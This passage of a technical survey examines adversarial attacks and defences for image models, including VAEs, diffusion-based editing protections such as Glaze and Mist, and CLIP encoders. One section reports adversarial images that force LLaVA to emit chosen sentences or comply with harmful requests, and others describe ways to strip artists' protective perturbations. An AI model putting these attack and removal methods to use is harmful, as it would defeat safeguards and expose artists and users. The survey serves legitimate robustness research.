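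They conclude that DRAW's repeated steps and its attention both make it more resistant. The latent attack results strongly support this, but an area of 0.95 is suspiciously high. An attacker who blended the two pictures should get an area of about 0.5 from any model that reconstructs blended pictures reasonably well, so the search for a matching code probably failed even though more effective perturbations existed. It is fairer to compare the models using whichever attack is stronger against each one. By that measure, the 16-step DRAW without attention scores 0.26, no better than the simple VAE. With attention, going from one step to 16 still raises the area from 0.33 to 0.47, so the repeated steps seem to help only when combined with attention.

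The curve requires no threshold but still depends on a measure of distance. If the attacker wants to change one figure in a contract, the original and the target differ in very few pixels. The axes rescale that distance to 1, so the score would be the same as for two entirely different pictures with the same trade-off. The score doesn't measure how much harm the change would do.

### Robustness as a probability

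A VAE's output can vary even when its input doesn't, so a definition of robustness has to allow for chance. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a model f r-robust to a perturbation δ if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½

In other words, the output has a probability above ½ of staying within a distance r, the tolerance, of the clean output. For a VAE, the clean output is the picture decoded from the clean input's mean code. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) replaces the ½ with a probability that the user can set.

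The robustness margin R is the ℓ2 budget within which every perturbation satisfies this condition. Camuto and his co-authors prove that, for small perturbations, it is at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation in the encoder's distribution, and p is the probability that, without an attack, the output is within r of the reference. J is the Jacobian of the mean code, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

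Suppose σ is 0.2, ‖J‖ is 0.5 and p is 97.7%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. The margin is then at least 0.8. A perturbation of that length moves the mean code by at most 0.4, or two standard deviations, which in the worst case reduces the 97.7% to 50%. The argument for percentile smoothing is the same, except that here the noise is already part of the VAE and is added to the code instead of the picture.

The formula suggests that a VAE can be made more robust by adding noise to the code or by making the code less sensitive to the input. Camuto and his co-authors tested the first method by adding a constant to the standard deviations of VAEs trained on MNIST. The measured margins grew, and the VAEs resisted attacks better. Too much noise has the opposite effect, because the outputs then vary so much that p falls below one half even without an attack.

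A β-VAE multiplies the KL divergence in the training loss by a number β. Raising β makes the encoder noisier and its Jacobian smaller. As the theory predicts, models with β = 10 had larger margins than those with β = 1, but raising β also makes reconstructions worse.

The definition does not directly measure that loss of accuracy, because it compares the output with the VAE's own output on the clean input. As with percentile smoothing, accuracy needs a separate check.

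### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct the code before decoding it. An altered kitten still looks like a kitten, so a code that decodes into a payment request is a poor match for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code z given the altered picture x* is proportional to

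p(x*|z) · p(z)

The first factor is high if the decoder turns z into something like x*, and the second is high if z is typical of the prior. The defence starts from the encoder's code and repeatedly proposes a new one, using the gradient of this probability and some random momentum. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that favours probable codes. This procedure is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method for drawing samples from a distribution.

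Kuzina and her co-authors tested it against untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget. For one attack, which moved the code as far as possible, they measured the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and altered pictures, where 1 means identical. Another attack was designed to fool a classifier that reads the code. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Measure | Budget | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, defended |
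|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Similarity | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0 | 90% | 76% | 78% | 56% |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.1 | 8% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.2 | 5% | 19% | 1% | 13% |

The defence clearly improved the reconstructions, especially on MNIST, but helped the classifier much less. On unaltered inputs, the reconstruction error fell, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, by 14 percentage points on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST. The abstract's claim that performance on unaltered inputs does not decrease is therefore true only of reconstruction. The classifier may have lost accuracy because it was trained on the encoder's mean codes, not the corrected ones.

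On a coloured version of MNIST, the defended classifier had an accuracy of 16% at a budget of 0.1. Earlier papers on defences that change how the VAE is trained reported 73% to 94%. Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in those results, because the same papers also reported much larger reconstruction errors.

These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Kuzina and her co-authors consider this reasonable because the correction uses the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But in the kitten scenario, the attacker has the whole VAE. They also tried an attack that takes the correction into account and found it much harder to carry out. However, they used only projected gradient descent, which can fail when it has to work through many random steps, because the gradients are poor. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might do better.

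The defence also improved the reconstructions on NVAE, the model with several levels of latent codes, but the same caution applies. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later found much stronger attacks on this model, and nobody has established whether the defence would withstand them.

In the kitten scenario, the sender would have to run the correction, because the receiver never sees the original picture. More simply, the sender could decode the code before sending it and compare the result with the original. This check would expose a kitten that decodes into a payment request, and it takes one run of the decoder instead of hundreds of steps. But it might miss a changed figure in a contract, because a VAE's reconstructions are slightly inaccurate even without an attack.

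### Attacks on compressed data

The comparison would not help if someone altered the code after the sender transmitted it. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, study this attack by searching for the change to the code, within an ℓ2 limit, that most damages the decoded picture. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the pictures got worse as the limit increased. Lu and Chen report that autoencoders without random codes resisted this attack better than VAEs, although VAEs tend to be more robust when the attacker alters the input picture.

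A limit on the size of the change is hard to justify when an attacker alters the latent code. Such a limit keeps people from noticing changes to a picture, but nobody looks at a latent code. The attacker could replace the code with that of another picture unless the receiver can detect large changes.

Newer work attacks neural networks for image compression, which makes the scenario of Kos and his co-authors more realistic. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) defines an attack on such a network as a perturbation that makes the decoded picture differ as much as possible from the original. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) develops targeted white-box attacks meant to make different pictures compress to the same string of bits. The success of this latent attack can be checked without labels or a tolerance, because two strings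 are either identical or not, but people still have to judge whether the two pictures differ in a way that matters. *Control Your View* (2026) studies attacks that change what a high-resolution picture shows after compression.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also contain a VAE, and *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) adapts adversarial training to it. In one test, an attack counts as successful if the score from CLIP, a neural network that compares images with text, falls below 0.25. CLIP replaces the oracle here, so the success rate depends on CLIP's scores as well as on the threshold.

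## Diffusion models and perturbations that protect images

Stable Diffusion uses its VAE only to compress and decompress pictures. A diffusion model generates them by gradually removing noise, as GenCast does to forecast the weather. People can give the program a photograph and ask it to change the scene, or give it an artist's paintings and ask for new ones in the same style. Some photographers and artists who object to this add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them. They want the program to produce bad pictures from them, so testing the method requires a way to tell bad pictures from good ones.

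### Learning to remove noise

Training starts with a real picture x₀ and adds random noise a little at a time:

xₜ₊₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜεₜ

Here εₜ is fresh Gaussian noise, bₜ sets its strength, and aₜ fades the picture slightly. After enough steps, only noise remains. A network ε_θ receives the noisy picture and the number of the step, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ₊₁, t)‖²

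To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, adds and removes noise in the VAE's latent code instead of in the picture, then decodes the cleaned code into a picture. At every step, the network also receives a numerical version of the user's text prompt, which steers the result. To edit a photograph, the program starts from the photograph's latent code with some noise added, so the new picture keeps part of the photograph's content.

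### Making a picture improbable

The training pictures have no labels, but the denoising task has a correct answer because the program sampled the noise itself. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to define an adversarial example for a diffusion model. It is the altered picture x + δ, within the perturbation budget, to which the model assigns the lowest probability, p_θ(x + δ).

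Nobody can calculate this probability in practice, because it depends on every sequence of noisy pictures that could have led to x + δ. The training loss provides a limit:

−log p_θ(x) ≤ L(x)

Apart from weights and constants, L(x) is the expected denoising error for the picture x. The method, AdvDM, therefore looks for a perturbation that raises this error. It uses the same iterated gradient sign method as attacks on classifiers, but draws new noise before each of its 40 steps. Each step moves a pixel by 1/255, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

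A one-pixel example shows why the error measures how unusual a picture is. Suppose every training picture has a brightness of 0 and a single step adds noise ε. The network then learns to treat its whole input as noise. For a pixel of brightness 0.1, the noisy input is 0.1 + ε, the network predicts noise of 0.1 + ε, and the squared error is 0.01. Brightening the pixel to 0.2 raises the error to 0.04.

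The inequality is less useful for an attack than for training. Training lowers L, and with it the upper limit on −log p_θ, but an attack that raises L doesn't necessarily raise −log p_θ. If −log p_θ is 5, for example, an attack could raise L from 6 to 9 without changing the probability.

The definition also doesn't require the model to make a mistake. Real paintings don't contain adversarial noise, so even a perfect model should assign the altered painting a lower probability than the original. By Freiesleben's standard, a correct output like this can't make an input adversarial. The argument for calling the alteration an attack depends on its effect when someone later uses the altered picture to generate new ones.

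### Attacking the encoder or the edited image

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, developed two targeted attacks, known together as PhotoGuard. The encoder attack is the latent attack on VAEs again, aimed at the code of some useless picture, such as a plain grey one. The diffusion attack compares finished pictures instead, by minimising

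‖f(x + δ) − x′‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the whole editing process, including the prompt, and x′ is the grey picture itself.

One example uses a photograph of two men watching tennis and a prompt that asks for two men at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the edit still shows two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws, because the prompt still steers the denoising. After the diffusion attack, the suits disappear too.

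The diffusion attack needs much more computing power and memory because its gradient has to pass through every denoising step. The full calculation exceeded the 40 GB of memory on the researchers' largest processor, so they used only a few steps, a shortcut similar to the one in the GenCast attack. The photograph's owner also doesn't know which prompt someone else will type, so a perturbation calculated with one prompt has to work with others.

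Both attacks are white-box. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most powerful image editors are now black boxes that users can reach only through a company's interface. An image owner who wants protection from them must rely on transfer or find another method.

### Why owners alter their own pictures

People can edit a photograph posted online into a fake scene, and an artist may lose customers to a program that copies her style. The owner of a picture can't control which programs other people use, but she can change the picture before publishing it. A perturbation that spoils a program's output without visibly damaging the picture would let her keep publishing.

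Copying a style usually takes more than a single edit. In textual inversion, a forger uses about five pictures to find an artificial word, a list of numbers that represents the pictures' content or style in later prompts. In fine-tuning, the forger trains the model further on the artist's work. This changes the model's parameters, so a perturbation that disrupts fine-tuning partly resembles poisoning, although the artist doesn't choose the training data.

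*Glaze* (2023) describes a free program for artists that its developers released in March 2023. Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in a different style and then perturbs the original until its latent code resembles the copy's. It minimises

‖E(x + δ) − t‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

where E is the encoder and t is the copy's code. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look to people. The second term costs nothing until that difference exceeds p, so p works as a soft perturbation budget.

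*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines two kinds of attack loss because earlier protections often failed when the forger switched to another imitation method. Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoising error, as AdvDM does, but alternates perturbation updates with fine-tuning steps so that the perturbation accounts for changes in the forger's model.

### Scores that disagree

Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM with textual inversion, using two standard scores to measure how far the generated pictures differed from the ones used to make the artificial word. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of the features that an image classifier computes for each collection. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features lie close to those of a real picture. Good protection should give a high FID and a low precision.

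The table shows their results for 100 photographs of airplanes and 1,000 generated pictures.

| Budget (out of 255) | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.03 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 54.49 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 116.79 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 186.05 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 240.30 | 0.001 |

At a budget of 2, the protection barely changed FID, yet precision fell by more than half. This can happen because FID compares the mean and spread of features across each whole collection of pictures. Suppose each picture has one feature, the real pictures have the values −1 and 1, and the generated ones have −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Both collections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is zero even though no generated value matches a real one.

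The scores also gave conflicting evidence about whether a forger could remove the protection. Liang and colleagues found that after one kind of image cleaning, FID recovered noticeably but precision did not. They concluded that cleaning could not fully restore what the model would have learned from the originals.

Salman and colleagues evaluated PhotoGuard on 60 edits. They compared the edit of the protected photograph with the edit of the unaltered one and counted a large difference as success.

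| Perturbation | FID | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.91 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.58 |

The order matches the visual results, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The paper describes the edits after random noise as almost identical to the reference, although a PSNR of 19 dB would normally indicate heavy damage. Sixty pictures are far too few for a dependable FID, which requires estimating the spread of about 2,000 features. As with the red car and the blue car, a different edit isn't necessarily worse. If the prompt asks for a black cow on a beach, a different black cow on another part of the beach would count as protection.

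They therefore also used CLIP to measure how well each edit matched its prompt. The match got worse after the diffusion attack, which suggests that the forger would no longer get the requested picture.

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found the opposite. They applied PhotoGuard to more than 8,000 captioned photographs and edited each one with two prompts, one close to its caption and one far from it. In 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the prompt and the scoring program, the edit of the protected photograph matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one. For another set of photographs, edited with prompts that asked for a famous painting style, the figures were 68% and 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, they were between 54% and 57%.

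Random noise also improved the match on average. Tang and colleagues explain that a diffusion model replaces noisy regions with new content, so extra noise gives the prompt more influence. The two results may be compatible, because Salman and colleagues expected the prompt to keep its influence after PhotoGuard's encoder attack, and Tang and colleagues don't specify in their main text which PhotoGuard attack they used.

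However, an edit can match the prompt closely even when the protection has worked. If the model ignored the tennis photograph and drew two strangers at a wedding, the edit would match the prompt without depicting the two men in the photograph. Tang and colleagues require a successful forgery to share content with the original, but their main score doesn't measure this. To judge an edit, one would have to check whether it matches the prompt, shares content with the original and looks realistic.

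*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports a related problem with a model trained to produce a chosen pattern whenever someone tries to edit a protected picture. In one test, the model produced shapeless texture instead of the pattern. The edit failed either way, but the score, which measures the distance between pictures, could not show that the defense was no longer working as intended.

### What human raters preferred

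People can consider all these qualities at once, though they may weigh them differently. Attacks on text generators also depend on judgement, since they succeed when a human or automatic judge rates the output unacceptable.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, used human raters to test Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each. Each fine-tuned model generated images of ten subjects, such as a piano or a castle in the jungle.

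Raters saw two pictures of the same subject, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five people judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. The score is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art. Perfect protection would give about 0%, and 50% would mean protection made no difference. This works better than asking whether a forgery succeeded, because the model sometimes copies a style badly even from unprotected art.

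Hönig and colleagues tried four ways to weaken the protection, mostly with existing tools. The table compares the most effective one with plain fine-tuning on the protected pictures. Each figure comes from 500 votes.

| Tool | Quality, no removal | Style, no removal | Quality, best method | Style, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
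| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

The best method removed most of the protection. Glaze was also weaker than its developers had reported, even when the forger didn't try to remove it. Their evaluation implied a score of at most 10% on this scale, but they had used a different fine-tuning program. An artist can't choose the forger's program, so Glaze's sensitivity to that choice is a serious weakness.

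The paper's introduction claims that the forgeries can be indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected art, which goes a little further than these figures. With Glaze, raters still preferred the picture from unprotected art about six times in ten. Hönig and colleagues reach average scores of 51% to 62% only by taking, for each picture, whichever of the four methods the raters liked best. Choosing the winner this way can raise the score by chance alone. If five raters tossed a coin for each of four equally good pictures, the picture with the most votes would average about 72%. If the same votes both chose the winner and gave its score, as seems to be the case, a score just over 50% is not evidence of a perfect forgery.

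The results also varied greatly between artists. Against Mist, the best method's quality score ranged from 12% to 66%. The lowest score was for an artist whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures. An artist can't easily tell where in this range her own work falls.

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and had to answer at least 80% of the control questions correctly. Few were likely to be experts. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose flaws in the tools. They argue that ordinary viewers matter because such viewers might buy a forgery instead of the real thing. That reason is fair when the harm is lost sales, but an artist might notice failures of style that these raters missed.

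### The developers' reply

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) of the Glaze team objected that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists whose styles the model had not already learned well. This objection does not apply to Hönig and colleagues' best method, which scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

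The developers of Glaze confirmed on their website that the new method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They added that it often damages the picture, because it discards some of the original pixels along with the perturbation. They said the damage is worst in faces and heavily textured art, while flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are easier to copy.

Hönig and colleagues had checked for such damage by applying the method to unprotected art. Raters preferred the processed picture in 50% of votes for quality and 48.3% for style. But the check covered only two pictures by each of six artists, with 60 votes per question, so the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower. It also couldn't rule out serious damage to particular styles.

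The developers released version 2.1 with changes aimed at this method, but they tested it on only a few pictures, too few to establish how well it works. The evidence against version 2.0 and the second version of Mist is also limited, since Hönig and colleagues judged both by eye on one artist's work.

The two teams disagree more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The developers compare Glaze to spam filters and virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They say artists understand that they will have to update the program and treat their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues reply that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

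The comparison with spam filters is imperfect because an updated filter protects its user from the next message, while an updated Glaze can't change the copies that a forger has already downloaded. Still, the scores without removal were well below 50% for all three tools, so the tools did hinder forgers who made no effort to get around them. Their practical value depends on how many forgers make that effort, which neither team measured.

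### Evidence since then

*AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that people had downloaded Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, almost nine million times by June 2025. It also describes research that found neither tool could reliably keep models from learning from artists' work.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose image models can remove several kinds of protective perturbation with no knowledge of how the protection works. Its eight case studies cover six protection schemes, including Mist, as well as some watermarks.

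In a test of Mist, 15 people compared pictures of cats that a model had generated after learning from different sets of photographs. When a commercial image model had first processed the protected photographs, participants judged the resulting pictures more fitting than those from unprotected photographs in over 80% of pairs. The processing had apparently improved the photographs as well as removing the perturbation. That would help a forger, but it means a high score doesn't show how faithfully the processing preserved the original content.

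The study gives weaker evidence about Mist. Participants judged how well the pictures showed a cat, and their judgements did not differ significantly between unprotected and Mist-protected photographs, even when nobody had tried to remove the protection. With 100 pairs spread over five conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. But if Mist had little effect on these pictures, the good results after processing are weak evidence of how much protection the processing removed.

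Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build a perturbation that would survive the removal by including an image model in the search. When they did this for a tool that protects faces, only about three of 17 pictures stayed protected. The search stopped improving after four rounds, so a stronger perturbation might exist that the optimization failed to find.

Newer tools try to make perturbations that survive cleaning, the processing used to remove them. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a diffusion model to generate a perturbation in about a second per picture, without a separate search for each one. One version learns from scores calculated after random cleaning, and it gave the strongest protection of the methods compared when the cleaning was light. Stronger perturbations protected images better but were easier to see.

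*BlurGuard* (2025), which proposes another protection method, acknowledges that no perturbation helps if an unprotected copy of the image is already online. It suggests that companies could instead restrict access to the editing models, for example by blocking unverified users. That would not affect models that people already run on their own computers.

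## Learning without labels: image encoders and clustering

The encoder inside a variational autoencoder or Stable Diffusion comes with a decoder, so an attacker can judge a change in the encoder's output by the picture the decoder produces from it. Many other image encoders have no decoder. They turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to label the picture, caption it or find similar ones. Training a good encoder is expensive, so developers often start from a public one trained on unlabelled pictures. A weakness in a public encoder can therefore affect many programs.

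A picture has no single correct embedding, because rotating all the embeddings together would leave the distances between them unchanged and the encoder just as useful. An attacker therefore has to compare the altered picture's embedding with other embeddings, usually that of the unaltered picture.

### Pushing an embedding away from its original

The simplest attack looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest:

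maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder. The attacker needs no label and doesn't have to know what the embedding will be used for. The reference is the clean output, as in the attack on colorization, so the search again has to start from a random point near the unaltered picture.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, ran this attack on DINO, an encoder trained without labels. They measured the effect with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 1%.

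### Adversarial training without labels

Many encoders learn by comparing images. In contrastive learning, the training program makes two random versions of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar embeddings and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. For a version with embedding z, the loss is

−log( e^(s(z, z⁺)/κ) / (e^(s(z, z⁺)/κ) + Σ e^(s(z, z⁻)/κ)) )

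where s is cosine similarity, z⁺ is the embedding of the other version, and the sum runs over the embeddings z⁻ of different pictures. The constant κ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attack the encoder by perturbing a picture to maximise this loss. Suppose κ is 0.5 and there is only one other picture. If the first picture's embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to that of its matching version and 0.1 to that of the other picture, the loss is 0.18. A perturbation that changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.8 raises the loss to 1.46, and the embedding is now closer to the other picture's than to the matching version's.

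Their training method, RoCL, treats the altered picture as a third version of the original and trains the encoder to give all three versions similar embeddings. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every row uses labels to train the classifier, but only the last also uses them to train the encoder.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 91.25% | 0.63% |
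| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| RoCL, classifier trained on attacked pictures | 80.43% | 47.69% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% |

On these figures, an encoder can learn about as much robustness without labels as with them. A later paper, *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022), reports less favourable results for RoCL under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Accuracy was 24.11% with an ordinary classifier and 31.81% with one trained on attacked pictures. The stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Under a plain gradient attack, the later paper reports 32.47% after 200 steps, while Kim and colleagues report 39.74% after 100 steps, so the two tests may have used different trained copies of the encoder.

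Kim and colleagues also tried other attack losses during training and concluded that the contrastive loss was the most effective. But the squared distance between embeddings gave almost the same accuracy under attack (40.12%) and higher accuracy on unaltered pictures (88.35%). Cosine similarity gave only 9.30% accuracy under attack.

The label-free attack also transferred well. Perturbations that maximised RoCL's contrastive loss reduced the accuracy of the supervised, adversarially trained network to 47.25%, while those made for RoCL with a labelled classifier reduced it only to 69.83%. Oddly, doubling the perturbation budget did not make the label-free attack stronger.

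### Keeping CLIP's embeddings in place

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million pictures and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. A program can label a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picking the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP's image encoder also supplies the visual input for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two language models that answer questions about pictures.

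Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted to make the image encoder robust without retraining any of the programs that depend on it. Their method, FARE, adjusts the encoder φ to minimise the sum, over the training pictures, of

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The maximum includes the case δ = 0, so a low loss also means that unaltered pictures keep almost their original embeddings. Training used ImageNet pictures without their labels and took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP had originally required.

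An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked pictures with their ImageNet labels. Its loss depends on cosine similarity, so tripling an embedding's length would not change the loss. But LLaVA uses the full embedding, so its input would be very different.

The table compares the original encoder with versions trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to human-written captions. The other rows show accuracy, and the zero-shot figures are averages over 13 image datasets.

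| Test | Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA captions (CIDEr) | 0 | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| LLaVA captions (CIDEr) | 4/255 | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA answers to questions | 0 | 74.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA answers to questions | 4/255 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Zero-shot classification | 0 | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
| Zero-shot classification | 4/255 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 32.4% |
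| ImageNet classification | 0 | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet classification | 4/255 | 0.0% | 44.3% | 33.3% |

FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on unaltered pictures. Under attack, the two methods perform similarly except on ImageNet, where TeCoA benefits from having trained on the labels. The captions come from COCO and the questions from VQAv2, and the tests under attack use 500 pictures from each.

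Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than the zero-shot average suggests. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, FARE reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.6% to 18.3%. The objective preserves the original embeddings only for the training pictures, and satellite images look very different from most of ImageNet. Training against a budget of 2/255 kept average accuracy higher, at 67.0%, but it dropped to 20.5% under an attack of 4/255.

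Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. They tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 attack steps. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original CLIP, and none did with the FARE encoder in the table. Scoring this test doesn't require correct captions, but the test also doesn't show whether the captions were still good. The untargeted attack reduced the CIDEr score of the captions produced with FARE from 102.4 to 40.9.

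The FARE encoder also helped against pictures designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when it used the original CLIP and 13 when it used FARE. Attacks with a budget of 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 and 15, and attacks with a budget of 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, because better attacks might do more damage.

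More recent work uses captions again. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked pictures from the web and their captions. For one version of CLIP, it reports an average accuracy of 56.07% on unaltered pictures from 14 collections and 33.62% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255.

### When a large shift does no harm

A large shift in an embedding matters only if it changes the output of the program that uses the embedding. Suppose a picture has the embedding (3, 1) and a classifier labels it a cat whenever the second number is positive. A shift of (−2.5, 0) doesn't change the label, but a shift of (0, −1.2) does, although it is less than half as long.

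Schlarmann and colleagues prove a limit on how much a shift in an image's embedding can affect zero-shot classification. If an embedding of length L moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/L. With a length of 10 and a shift of 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1, so the predicted label cannot change if its similarity exceeds that of every other label by more than 0.2. A larger shift may still be harmless. For example, a shift that only lengthens the embedding leaves every similarity unchanged.

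In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) divide the drop in performance that an embedding attack causes on a task by the drop from an attack aimed directly at that task. They call the result relative efficiency, which is 100% when the two attacks do equal harm. In one example, a perturbation that targeted the embeddings misled both a classifier and a program that marks the objects in a picture. Perturbations made for one of these tasks worked less well on the other. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack that also uses one perturbation against several tasks, but additionally disrupts the encoder's attention, which controls how the encoder weighs different parts of a picture.

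Kowalczuk and colleagues had run both kinds of attack on DINO before and after fine-tuning it with DeACL, an adversarial method that trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of altered pictures close to those of the clean originals. The last column below applies Pulfer and colleagues' formula to these results. Segmentation assigns each pixel to an object or class, and its score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Depth estimation predicts the distance to each point in the picture, and its score measures error, so lower is better.

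| Task | Encoder | No attack | Embedding attack | Direct attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Standard | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Segmentation score | Standard | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 89% |
| Segmentation score | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 43% |
| Depth error | Standard | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |
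| Depth error | Fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 23% |

The fine-tuned encoder resists the embedding attack fairly well but offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows the task. A developer who tested it only against the embedding attack would think it much safer than it is.

FARE also trains on shifts in the embedding, but it kept much of its accuracy under direct attacks. Differences in training may explain this. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned with a budget of 4/255 and tested with twice that. They also describe DeACL as training on examples made for the original encoder, whereas FARE makes new ones as the encoder changes. On STL-10, whose pictures come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned DINO encoder did somewhat better, with 23% accuracy under direct attack.

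Even without a particular task in mind, a researcher needs a way to judge whether an attack has moved a picture's embedding too far. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compares the shift with the distances between the embeddings of randomly chosen pictures. For MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, 50 attack steps moved the typical embedding further than 99.9% of those distances. Yet in only an estimated 0.254% of cases was an altered picture's embedding closer to that of a random other picture than to that of its own original. The attack therefore seems to push embeddings mostly into empty space, not towards those of other pictures.

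Even that small percentage could ruin an image search, because in a collection of 10,000 pictures, about 25 would on average be closer to the altered picture than its original is. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's test, the original was never the nearest picture to the altered one. After their strongest adversarial training, it was the nearest 64.4% of the time, but the accuracy of a linear probe on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 57%.

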